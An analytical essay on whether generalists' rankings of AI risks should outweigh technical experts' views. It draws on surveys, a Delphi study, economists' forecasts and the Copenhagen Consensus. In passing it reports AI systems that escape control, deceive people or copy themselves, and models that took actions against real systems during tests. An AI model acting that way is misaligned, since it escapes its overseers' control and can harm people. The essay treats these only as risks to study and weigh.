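# How much authority generalists' rankings of AI risks should carry against technical experts

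## What a cross-domain ranking of AI risk is made of

A cross-domain ranking orders dangers from different fields, or the remedies for them, on a single scale. Artificial intelligence now appears in such rankings alongside pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Many of the people who make these rankings are economists, political scientists, foreign-policy experts or professional forecasters who do not build or study AI systems. Many technical specialists say these people know too little about AI to rank it. The usual reply is that knowing one field well does not prepare someone to compare it with another.

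Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity*, a *New York Times* article of September 2026, quotes both sorts of person. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, said that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". He said people wrongly think flying is more dangerous than driving. AI alarms them because it is poorly understood and feels out of their control. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, compared an AI that escapes from a laboratory and kills millions with a virus that does the same. He said "the worry is the virus" and called the comparison "no contest".

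Hammitt's remark is about perception. Cars and planes both have long accident records, so he can say that people misjudge the risk of flying. AI catastrophes have no such record, so no one can tell from the newness of the fear whether it is too large. Etzioni, the technical specialist of the two, makes the bolder comparison. He supposes that an AI catastrophe and a virus escaping from a laboratory would each kill millions, so he is comparing only their probabilities, and he too is an outsider on the probability of a laboratory escape. Technical specialists also disagree about the AI probability. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026).

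### What people rank

Etzioni compared AI with another danger. Other rankings compare AI risks with each other. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 such risks, from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. Others rank remedies, as the Copenhagen Consensus does when it asks economists how best to spend money on the world's problems. Someone who is good at one of these tasks may not be good at the others. Comparing AI with pandemics requires some knowledge of both. Ranking 24 AI risks requires more detailed knowledge of AI, which is why Saeri and colleagues chose people who work on the subject over generalist forecasters. Ranking remedies requires some idea of what they achieve and what they cost.

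A severity ranking orders dangers by both how likely and how bad they are, and disregards what anyone could do about them. Broad and Metz cite the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, who in 2020 estimated a one in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic over the next hundred years, and they present this estimate as low. It is perhaps low as a probability, but if the catastrophe killed everyone, the expected toll would be some 270 million deaths, given a world population of about eight billion.

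A cost-benefit ranking orders remedies by how much good each does per unit of money, and it can contradict a severity ranking. Hammitt explained why in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, an older article about the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 1987 the agency's staff compared the risks it was responsible for and found that its spending followed the public's view of the largest risks more than their own. Hammitt imagines three risks, A, B and C, with A the largest and C the smallest. A little extra money would reduce C the most, A less and B the least. Anyone who wants to cut the total risk should therefore fund C first, whereas someone following a severity ranking would fund A.

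Ranking by severity does have the advantage of needing much less information. Hammitt accepts it as a shortcut where the biggest dangers are also the ones that money reduces fastest. It is an open question whether that holds for AI. Saeri and colleagues say their list is based on perceived danger and leaves out cost and benefit.

### The formula and its components

The logic of a cost-benefit ranking fits on one line:

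**benefit per dollar = (probability × harm × share of the risk removed) ÷ cost**

Probability is the chance that the danger occurs within a stated period, and harm is the damage if it does. The share of the risk removed is the fraction that the remedy eliminates, and cost is the price of that remedy. A severity ranking uses only probability multiplied by harm.

Harm usually comes in several kinds, so the formula also needs weights:

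**harm = (weight₁ × deaths) + (weight₂ × money lost) + (weight₃ × damage to democratic institutions) + …**

The weights set how much of one kind of harm equals a given amount of another. A ranking combines these five inputs: probability, harm, share removed, cost and weights. People can disagree about any one while accepting the rest.

This example uses invented numbers for two remedies: screening orders for synthetic DNA to guard against an engineered pandemic, and research on keeping control of advanced AI systems.

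| | DNA screening | AI control research |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the danger in ten years | 1% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 10 million | 500 million |
| Expected deaths (probability × deaths) | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Share of the risk removed | 20% | 1% |
| Expected deaths averted | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Deaths averted per $1 million | 20 | 10 |

Losing control of AI is five times as severe as the pandemic, but DNA screening averts twice as many expected deaths per dollar as the research. If the research removed 3% of the risk instead of 1%, and nothing else in the table changed, it would avert 15,000 expected deaths, or 30 per million dollars, and move to the top of the list.

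Raising the probability of the AI danger from 0.1% to 0.3% would have had the same effect, because the formula multiplies the two components. A reader who sees only the final ranking cannot tell which component decided it. Actual estimates can differ by much more than a factor of three. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments whose estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%, a 35-fold spread.

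Saeri and colleagues' own results show how cost can end up deciding the order. They asked experts for the chance of catastrophe by 2030, once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. The average answer fell from 21.5% to 12% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and from 16.6% to 7% for harm from races between developers. Dangerous capabilities got the higher estimate under both assumptions, but the mitigations lowered each estimate by roughly ten percentage points. The formula counts that reduction, which equals the probability times the share removed. If the two harms were equally large, only the cost of the mitigations would separate them. The experts had no cost to work with, because the question left each of them to imagine their own set of policies.

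Forecasts can fill in more of the formula for one biological danger. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 superforecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. (Superforecasters are selected for a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts on many subjects.) The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. With that AI capability, the estimate was 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against users who try to get round the safeguards, and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

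On those medians, the two measures together remove about two thirds of the risk in that scenario, or 0.85 percentage points. Multiplying this by 100,000 deaths gives at least 850 expected deaths averted in the year. This figure is rough because subtracting one median from another is not the same as asking people for the difference. Still, someone who knew the price of screening and safeguards could use it to complete a cost-benefit calculation.

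### Weights and categories

The weights are harder to set, because forecasts cannot supply them. The scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their panel classed more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses and the global collapse of democracy all as "catastrophic". If the first two thresholds were treated as equivalent, each death would be valued at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues did not intend that valuation, and they warn that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million, which would change its weight a hundredfold.

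A ranking implies weights even if nobody states them. In Hammitt's example, a panel ranks the loss of 100 million acres of wetland as worse than the extinction of one songbird species, and the extinction as worse than the loss of one million acres. The panel has implicitly valued the species at between one million and 100 million acres of wetland. Hammitt adds that specialists in risk assessment have little particular expertise in human preferences and values. Partly for that reason, American states and cities that later made their own environmental rankings included members of the public.

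People do not always prefer the programme that saves the most lives. Hammitt reports a survey by the economists Maureen Cropper and Uma Subramanian that compared pairs of public programmes. For some pairs, an estimated 30 to 40% of respondents preferred one programme even though the other would save 20 to 100 times as many lives. They also cared, for instance, about whether people could control the risk and whether the funding was fair. A ranking could follow those preferences or override them, and a better forecast would not settle which it should do.

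Even a count of expected deaths involves a choice of this kind. Suppose that 1,000 residents of a town each face an independent one-in-1,000 risk of death, or that two of them each face a one-in-two risk and the rest face none. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Spreading the risk is fairer, but concentrating it guarantees that no more than two people die. Hammitt cites a proof by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney that nobody can consistently want both an equal spread of risk and protection against large death tolls. This conflict matters for AI rankings because many of them compare frequent, modest harms with a small chance of an enormous one.

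A ranking also depends on how risks are divided into items. Hammitt notes that air pollution may rank high as a single entry, but if it is split into ozone, carbon monoxide and fine particles, some will rank high and others low. He finds no principle for deciding how to divide risks. AI risks present the same problem. The weapons and cyberattacks category that Saeri and colleagues used covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone person misusing a tool that anyone can buy.

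### Who counts as a specialist

In this dispute, a generalist is someone who ranks AI risks from outside the technical study of AI, such as an economist, a political scientist, a foreign-policy expert or a superforecaster. A technical specialist builds, tests or studies AI systems. "AI risk specialist" is a broader term for someone who works on the harms of AI, on either the technical or the policy side.

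People easily confuse the last two. Participants in Saeri and colleagues' panel needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The panel included policy advisers as well as AI researchers, so it would be a mistake to quote the result as the opinion of AI engineers. Saeri and colleagues call the participants AI risk specialists and add that these specialists are not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions.

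Who counts as a generalist or a specialist also depends on the question. An economist is a specialist on growth in gross domestic product (GDP) but an outsider on what AI systems will be able to do, and the reverse is true of an AI engineer. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and AI policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public about both subjects. The working paper of the same name splits the AI experts into company employees and policy researchers, making five groups. The label made little difference to forecasts of US economic growth, which the median respondent in each group expected to be 2.5% a year.

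In the biosecurity survey, the biologists were the specialists on epidemics, but most participants thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. The superforecasters expected a similar wait. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team by April 2025. A biologist's estimate of how much such an AI would raise the danger may still be sound, because it does not depend on when the AI arrives. But a forecast of the risk in a given year requires estimates of both the increase in danger and the arrival date.

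### Degrees of authority

A ranking can carry more or less authority. At the lowest level it carries none, and a decision-maker who learns of it should change nothing. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, comes close to this view of extinction forecasts. The Los Angeles Times reports that he calls them "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. This objection applies as much to Hubinger's 10% as to any economist's figure. It is also hard to apply consistently, because Vermeer and his colleagues made a judgment about probability when they concluded that anyone who tried to cause extinction would face significant constraints.

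A ranking may instead count as evidence. How far it moves the decision-maker's estimate then depends on the rankers' reasons and record, and better evidence can outweigh it. A ranking treated as the default has more force, because it holds until critics show a specific fault in it. A ranking with final authority holds even when a critic has a good argument against it.

Hammitt describes a chemical that may cause cancer at a rate too low for any practical experiment to detect. On the same evidence, regulators will find it safe if they presume such chemicals safe until someone proves harm, and dangerous if they presume them dangerous until someone proves safety. The chance of an AI catastrophe is similarly hard to test, so whoever sets the default presumption largely decides the conclusion.

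A decision-maker can grant the same person more authority on some components of a ranking than on others. They might use an economist's cost estimate as a default but treat that economist's probability of catastrophe as one piece of evidence among several.

One position in the dispute gives generalists the final say, because a ranking is a comparison and they practise comparing across fields. Another defers to technical specialists, because a comparison is worth little if the AI entries in it are wrong. The third divides authority by type of question, so that the people who know most about each component assess it and whoever is entitled to choose the weights does so.

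## Who ranks AI risks now, and what the rankings say

Since late 2025, foreign-policy experts, security officials, economists and AI risk specialists have all published rankings of AI risks, or something similar. Their results are not directly comparable because the underlying questions differ in the items compared, the measure used and the time period covered.

### AI among other dangers

Every November the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asks foreign-policy experts to assess thirty violent conflicts that are under way or might break out. They judge how likely each one is to start or get worse in the coming year, and how much that would affect US interests. The resulting severity ranking covers harm only so far as it affects the United States.

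According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Middle East Conflict, Russia-Ukraine War, and U.S.-Venezuela Tensions*, the more than 600 American experts surveyed for 2026 considered five scenarios both highly likely and high in impact: clashes in the West Bank, renewed fighting in Gaza, heavier attacks in the war between Russia and Ukraine, US strikes on Venezuela, and political violence inside the United States. After these five, the Council names an AI-enabled cyberattack on US infrastructure among the next worries, together with a renewed war between Iran and Israel and a crisis over Taiwan, but does not rank the three.

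AI appears on this list as a weapon. All thirty items are violent conflicts, so an expert who worried most about mass unemployment, or about an AI system that nobody could switch off, had nowhere to record it. The one-year horizon also favours wars already in progress. An expert on conflict can judge who might attack American infrastructure and why, but technical specialists would know more about how much AI adds to the attacker's abilities.

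For the first time, the Council also asked where the United States could help prevent or ease a conflict. The experts pointed to Ukraine and Gaza, where Washington has influence, and to Sudan and Syria, where it could do more to support international peace efforts. Of the four, only Ukraine and Gaza are in the top five for severity.

### Foreign-policy experts on the future of AI

The Council has also run a survey only about AI. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal asked members of the Council and of partner institutes abroad what they expected of AI in 2035. They received 362 responses, 237 of them complete. Respondents answered by moving two sliders. One ran from two or three actors being able to build the most advanced AI to dozens being able to. The other ran from common, enforced rules to a separate framework in every major country.

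More than 80% of respondents expected AI governance to be fragmented. 46% expected a few actors to build advanced AI, while 54% expected many. Only 10% put the slider near the middle, between 40 and 60.

Neither slider measures perceived danger, because someone who expects dozens of AI developers could give the same answer whether they welcome the competition or fear the extra chances of an accident. The question about whether domestic institutions are keeping pace with AI comes closer to a ranking. Only 5% of respondents believed that institutions were keeping pace. Respondents' main concerns on this question were job losses, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture, in which powerful AI firms gain influence over the bodies that oversee them.

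In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that the split over who will build AI comes from two views of the technology. On one view, better AI will keep requiring more data and computing power, so few will be able to afford it. On the other, new methods or chips will make it cheap enough for many. Experience in foreign policy does little to settle which view is right. Of the respondents who described their background, 73% rated their knowledge of international relations at four or five out of five, but only 39% did so for technical developments in AI. Still, 17% gave AI or computer science research as their main field. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected a few actors to dominate, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over.

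The same article describes a serious AI accident as the event that more than 70% of respondents thought most likely to trigger change. But respondents were judging which way governance would move if an accident happened, and more than 70% also thought a binding treaty would make governance more coherent. An event can have a large effect and a small chance of happening, so these answers don't show how likely either event is.

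### Security practitioners on the threats from AI

A survey for the Institute for Security and Technology, another American think tank, did include a ranking. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 practitioners to choose the top three threats that AI poses to US national security. The most common choice was misuse by adversaries, for instance to make biological or cyber weapons (72%), followed by automated disinformation (51%). Security weaknesses in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI tied at 39%.

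Most of the survey's respondents are AI risk specialists on the policy side rather than generalists, since 85% deal with AI risks or opportunities in their jobs and 87% have served in the US government. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations through professional networks and referrals, and they accept that this may have drawn in people who already considered AI important. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. All respondents also saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour those near the top.

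Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release about the survey, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreports the median as 33% of respondents expecting this loss of control. Only 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% to a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many of them evidently think that people could lose control of AI without millions dying. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, shortly before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had taken actions against real systems during tests.

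Of the 56 respondents who estimated the risk of catastrophe and also gave the highest risk they would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI leadership, 61% put the risk at or above their limit. They chose from ranges, and 16% chose the same range for both, so we can't tell which was higher for them. The other 45% clearly put the risk above their limit, so Tkeshelashvili and colleagues go too far when they write that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds their threshold. The limit is a matter of values, and it varied widely, from below a 1% chance of catastrophe for 35% of respondents to 20% or more for 12%.

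The respondents' remarks about missing technical expertise answered an open question about the biggest gap in how the US national security community understands AI. Many said the government has too few people who can assess AI systems for themselves, so it depends on the companies that sell them. One respondent described the policy community as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Others thought their colleagues overestimate AI in some areas and underestimate it in others. If so, raising or lowering all the community's estimates would not correct for the missing knowledge.

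Although 87% of respondents agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from public data, only 6% placed this among the top three threats. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a lack of technical expertise may be part of the reason here too. This inference is weak because the 87% plainly know about the capability, and each respondent could choose only three threats. Someone can believe that AI can piece together secrets from open sources and still consider an AI-designed pathogen worse. The remark that the Institute quotes in support came from the open question, where respondents were describing the whole community, not explaining this ranking.

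Agreement from specialists in a particular threat is a more useful test of the panel's ranking. Twenty-five respondents with expertise in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons answered extra questions, and 70% of them expected AI to raise the risk of bioweapons development meaningfully within three years. That fits the panel's choice of misuse as the top threat, although the group is small and was recruited through the same networks as the other respondents.

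### Economists on growth and remedies

Economists have examined remedies in more depth. The survey behind *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average. Of the 69 economists, 43 worked on growth and technological change and 24 on AI. Only two came from a third pool of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, so the results mostly reflect the views of working researchers.

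Respondents first estimated the chances of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, which economists gave a 38.6% chance on average, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person a day. In the moderate scenario (47.4%), it can handle almost all of those that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid scenario (14.0%), AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

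Respondents then forecast how they expected the US economy to turn out and how it would turn out under each scenario. This separates their beliefs about AI from their beliefs about how AI affects an economy.

| | Chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | Expected annual growth, 2045–49 | Annual growth, 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
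| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists and AI experts gave almost the same odds of substantial AI progress, but their economic growth forecasts for a world of rapid progress are nearly two percentage points apart. In a statistical breakdown, experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes was also mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. So knowing more about AI might resolve less of this dispute than one would expect. But this finding concerns growth, employment and inequality, and does not apply to the chance of a catastrophe.

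With no scenario assumed, economists expect little departure from trend by 2030. They expect labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 61.0%. They expect the richest tenth of households to hold 73.2% of wealth, up from 71.2% in 2023. In explaining their forecasts, they mention that electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and they cite an ageing population, trade wars, and limited supplies of energy and chips.

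The economists' forecasts for 2050 depart further from the usual projections. They expect labor force participation of 58.3%, whereas the Congressional Budget Office, which makes official projections for Congress, expects about 62%. If AI progress is rapid, the economists forecast 55%, with the richest tenth holding 80% of all wealth. That would be a large change, but wealth in the United States was last that concentrated in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

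Respondents also considered six policies. For each one they estimated the effect on growth and participation, and said whether they supported it.

| Policy | What it provides | Economists' median forecast for 2030 | Economists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers | Slightly higher growth and participation | 71.8% in favour |
| Expanded unemployment insurance | 75% of former salary for up to 18 months | No effect on either | 62.3% in favour |
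| "Manhattan Project" for AI | About $120 billion a year to speed up AI development | Largest rise in growth | 55.8% in favour |
| Universal basic income | $1,000 a month for every adult | Participation two points lower | 37.4% in favour |
| Tax on computing | $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy AI users of electricity | No effect on either | 45.9% against |
| Job guarantee | A federally funded job at $15 an hour or more | Largest rise in participation | 13.7% in favour |

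The last two columns do not match. Economists thought a job guarantee would do the most for participation, but they liked it least. They expected unemployment insurance to have no effect on either measure, yet a clear majority wanted it, some of them because they thought it would steady society regardless of its effect on growth. The public weighed things differently, and 57.1% favoured a job guarantee. Economists have a special claim to be heard on how a policy would affect participation. Their claim is weaker on whether the country should want a job guarantee, because that depends partly on how much weight people give to different outcomes.

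This ranking also doesn't weigh benefits against costs. Respondents answered yes, no or unsure to each policy, though the policies differ enormously in size. Giving $1,000 a month to some 270 million people would cost more than $3 trillion a year, about 27 times the cost of the Manhattan Project. The policies aren't remedies for catastrophe, either. Most are meant to help people through economic change, and the Manhattan Project would speed AI up.

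### AI risk specialists on 24 risks

The most detailed ranking of AI risks comes from a Delphi study of AI risk specialists. Panellists in a Delphi study answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 people from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. Panellists had to meet entry requirements on work or research, but they decided for themselves which of the 24 risks they knew well enough to rate, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

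For each risk, a panellist divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely each level was by 2030. The average level gives the severity score. Panellists did this once for business as usual and once with pragmatic mitigations. These were the five most severe under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
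|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. A government that adopted the economists' remedy, a Manhattan Project, might well add to this second risk, which a different panel identified.

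Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, so the order within the top five means very little. Ranking the risks by their chance of catastrophe would also push false information out of the top five, because misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) stood at about 17% on that measure.

The averaging explains part of this. One step up the scale adds one point to the score, but it can multiply the harm a thousandfold or more. Suppose risk A is certain to cause "substantial" harm, the third level, which means at most 99 casualties. Its score is 3. Risk B has a 60% chance of negligible harm and a 40% chance of a catastrophe with more than a million deaths. Its score is (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 5) = 2.6. Risk A ranks higher, even though risk B's expected death toll is more than 400,000. For anyone who cares mostly about the worst outcomes, the catastrophe column is therefore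 a better guide than the severity score.

Under business as usual, panellists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm (12% each); and inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation (11% each). No risk fell below 5%. Environmental harm overtook competitive dynamics when panellists assumed mitigations. They may think races between developers are easier to restrain than energy use, restraints may already exist, or the estimate for competitive dynamics may have had further to fall because it started higher. Saeri and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their study design.

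The percentages look alarming partly because the threshold for a catastrophe is lower than the word suggests. More than $100 billion in losses is enough, even with no deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the figure at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already caused more damage than that each year. The panellists may also have been unusually worried. Of 826 specialists who received a direct or forwarded invitation, 163 took part. The rest of the panel came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Panellists rated the areas they worked in, where their concern may be highest.

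The uneven harm scale also distorts the rankings. No one rated how tractable the risks are, although Saeri and colleagues point out that a moderate risk may be very easy to fix and a catastrophic one may have no available remedy.

### Why overreliance came both 20th and 8th

Overreliance means trusting AI too much, or depending on it too much practically or emotionally. It ranked 20th out of 24 risks for severity but 8th among the panel's top concerns. Only panellists who said they knew about overreliance rated its severity, but every panellist helped choose the top concerns, picking from all 24 risks the three they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030.

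Overreliance may look worse to non-specialists because anyone who uses a chatbot can picture someone becoming too attached to one, whereas the failure of an obscure safety mechanism is harder to imagine. Saeri and colleagues raise this possibility. It has some support from the specialists in overreliance, who rated the risk near the bottom even though any tendency to worry most about their own speciality would have raised their rating.

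But the question changed as well as the people answering it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists the ten areas of harm that the severity scale covered, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. The list omits emotional dependence and the weakening of a person's autonomy and social ties, which are central to the study's own definition of overreliance. A specialist could think these harms serious but find no obvious place to score them. The scale also had no place for harm to AI systems themselves. Panellists struggled to rate it, and Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts.

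Divided opinion also affects the two lists differently. Even the leading concern, weapons and cyberattacks, was a top-three choice for only 26.8% of the panel, so a risk that a fifth of panellists consider urgent and the rest consider trivial will do well on a list of top concerns but badly on an average.

A fairer test would keep the question fixed and compare the top-three choices of panellists who rated overreliance with those of panellists who did not. If the second group picked it much more often, that would be evidence that people overrate this risk when it lies outside their field. The published gap is compatible with that explanation, but equally compatible with a rating scale that failed to capture why overreliance matters. Weapons and cyberattacks, along with power centralisation, came near the top of both lists, so people's judgments were not always unreliable outside their own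 area. The outsiders were also still AI risk specialists, so the result is little evidence of how an economist or a superforecaster would do.

### Which rankings can be compared

| Source | Who answered | What they judged | Measure | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations | Over 600 American foreign-policy experts | 30 conflicts, including an AI-enabled cyberattack | Likelihood and impact on US interests | 2026 |
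| Brandt and Segal | 362 respondents, mostly from outside AI | Who can build advanced AI, and how coherent its governance is | Position on a slider | 2035 |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 security practitioners | Threats from AI to US national security | Share placing each threat in their top three | None stated for the ranking; 2050 for catastrophe |
| *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* | Economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public | The US economy and six policies | Forecasts, and share in favour | 2030 and 2050 |
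| Saeri and colleagues, severity | Panellists who knew each risk | 24 AI risks | Average level of harm, and chance of catastrophe | 2030 |
| Saeri and colleagues, top concerns | All panellists | The same 24 risks | Share placing each risk in their top three | 2030 |

The economists' survey allows the cleanest comparison between generalists and specialists, because both groups answered the same questions over the same months. Differences in wording therefore cannot explain any disagreement between economists and AI experts. However, the sample of AI experts is small, and half of them work on policy.

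The two top-three lists are similar enough to compare the order of their items. AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks lead both, and disinformation ranks high on both. The percentages aren't comparable, because they shrink as the list of options grows. If respondents picked three items at random, each item would get 12.5% on a list of 24 and 30% on a list of ten. The 72% of security practitioners who chose misuse were therefore not necessarily more worried about it than the 26.8% of the Delphi panel who chose weapons and cyberattacks.

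The catastrophe figures are not comparable. The security practitioners estimated the chance that AI would cause more than 10 million deaths by 2050, from any type of risk. The Delphi panel used a lower threshold for catastrophe and judged each category of risk separately, up to 2030. Someone could agree with the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and consistently answer well under 10% on the security survey.

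Agreement between these two groups also deserves some caution. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the Delphi study as a sign that AI experts share the practitioners' concern about information, but the result they cite is about which sectors of the economy are most exposed to AI risks, not which threats are most serious. The groups are not fully independent either, since Tkeshelashvili is one of the Delphi study's many co-authors, a large number of whom sat on its panel.

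## The case for giving generalists the deciding voice

People who would give generalists the final say start from the fact that budgets are limited. A government that spends a million dollars on testing AI models cannot spend the same million on vaccines or flood defences. The Economist argued in 2004 that governments already rank dangers when they fund some projects and not others, so they may as well rank them carefully. In their view, comparison is a separate skill. A virologist knows how well a vaccine works and an AI engineer knows how a model fails, but neither is trained to weigh vaccines against AI safety.

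Specialists may also overrate the dangers of their own subject, because many of them entered the field out of worry and because alarm can bring money and attention. Many past predictions of catastrophe were wrong, and a generalist who remembers them may judge the newest one more soberly.

The Copenhagen Consensus, founded by the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg, is the fullest attempt to put the budget argument into practice. Its first round, in 2004, covered ten global problems. AI was not one of them, but the round shows what economists do when they have the deciding voice over proposals from many fields.

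### How eight economists ranked 17 proposals

Nancy Stokey, a University of Chicago economist who sat on the panel, describes its work in *Giving Aid Effectively* (2006). The panel first cut a long list of global problems down to ten, including climate change, communicable diseases, civil war, malnutrition and trade barriers. For each problem, the organisers commissioned one specialist to propose several remedies and two others to criticise the proposals. The eight economists, three of them Nobel laureates, read the ten papers and twenty commentaries. They then spent five days in Copenhagen questioning the writers in two three-hour sessions a day, or about three hours per problem.

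The panel had to say how best to spend an extra $50 billion over five years. Each member ranked the proposals they felt able to judge. A proposal entered the group's list only if at least five of the eight members had ranked it, and its place depended on the median of their rankings. Of 38 proposals, 17 made the list.

| Rank | Proposals | Panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | HIV/AIDS control, micronutrients, free trade, malaria control | Very good |
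| 5–9 | New farming technologies, three water projects, cheaper business start-ups | Good |
| 10–13 | Skilled migration, infant nutrition, preventing low birth weight, basic health services | Fair |
| 14–17 | Guest workers, "optimal" carbon tax, Kyoto Protocol, "value-at-risk" carbon tax | Bad |

The three climate measures came 15th, 16th and 17th, and every panellist put them at the bottom. The Copenhagen Consensus announced that the panel would spend $27 billion on HIV/AIDS, $12 billion on malnutrition and $13 billion on malaria, a total of $52 billion, which is slightly more than the budget.

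Ranking by costs and benefits alone would have produced a different list. The Minneapolis Fed's *Setting Global Priorities* puts the benefits of HIV/AIDS control at nearly 40 times its cost and those of free trade at well beyond 40 times, yet free trade came third. Stokey recalls that some panellists marked it down because they saw little point in promoting such an old idea. The Copenhagen Consensus panel also said in its statement of results that it had given weight to "the demands of ethical or humanitarian urgency".

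Stokey thinks "rough estimate" is a generous description of some of the figures. She points out that accurate figures would have made the panel unnecessary, since anyone could have sorted the proposals by ratio. The economists' claim to authority therefore depends on their judgment in handling poor numbers.

The panel handled one question well, which was how to value a year of life. Many of the papers used the average income in the country concerned, often about $1,000. The panel thought this far too low and preferred to base the value on what people pay to reduce their own risk of death, for instance by buying cars with airbags. Evidence from rich countries suggested about five times annual income for each year of life. At a 5% discount rate, that made a life worth 5 × $1,000 ÷ 0.05 = $100,000, compared with $20,000 without the multiplier.

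A malaria specialist would have had no reason to check which value of life the paper on water used. The panel read all ten papers, so it could apply one value to all of them. This is an advantage of generalists, but it does not make them the right people to decide how high that value should be.

### The discount rate and the climate verdict

The panel also made the papers' treatment of time consistent, and here the consequences were larger. A discount rate converts future money into its value today. At 5% a year, $105 next year is worth $100 now. Most of the panel used 5%, which lay within the range of market interest rates and matched most of the proposals. William Cline, the economist who wrote the climate paper, favoured a far lower rate because the benefits of cutting emissions arrive after a century or more. Stokey reports how the choice affected the ratio of benefits to costs:

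| Discount rate | Value today of $100 in 100 years | Optimal carbon tax | Kyoto Protocol | Value-at-risk carbon tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 3% | $5.20 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5% | $0.76 | Lower still | Lower still | Lower still |

All three measures are worth their cost at a discount rate of 0%, but none is at 3%. The value-at-risk tax was designed for the worst case, in which doubling the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 9.3°C. The usual range was 1.5 to 4.5°C. This tax did best of the three without discounting, but the panel ranked it last on its list.

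The discount rate, which critics of the panel often blame for where climate ended up, explains the verdict of "bad" but explains less of the low rank. Even the undiscounted ratios for climate, about two to four, are far below the ratios of about 40 for the disease programmes. With Cline's assumptions, the climate measures might have risen past a few of the weaker proposals, but they would probably have stayed in the lower half.

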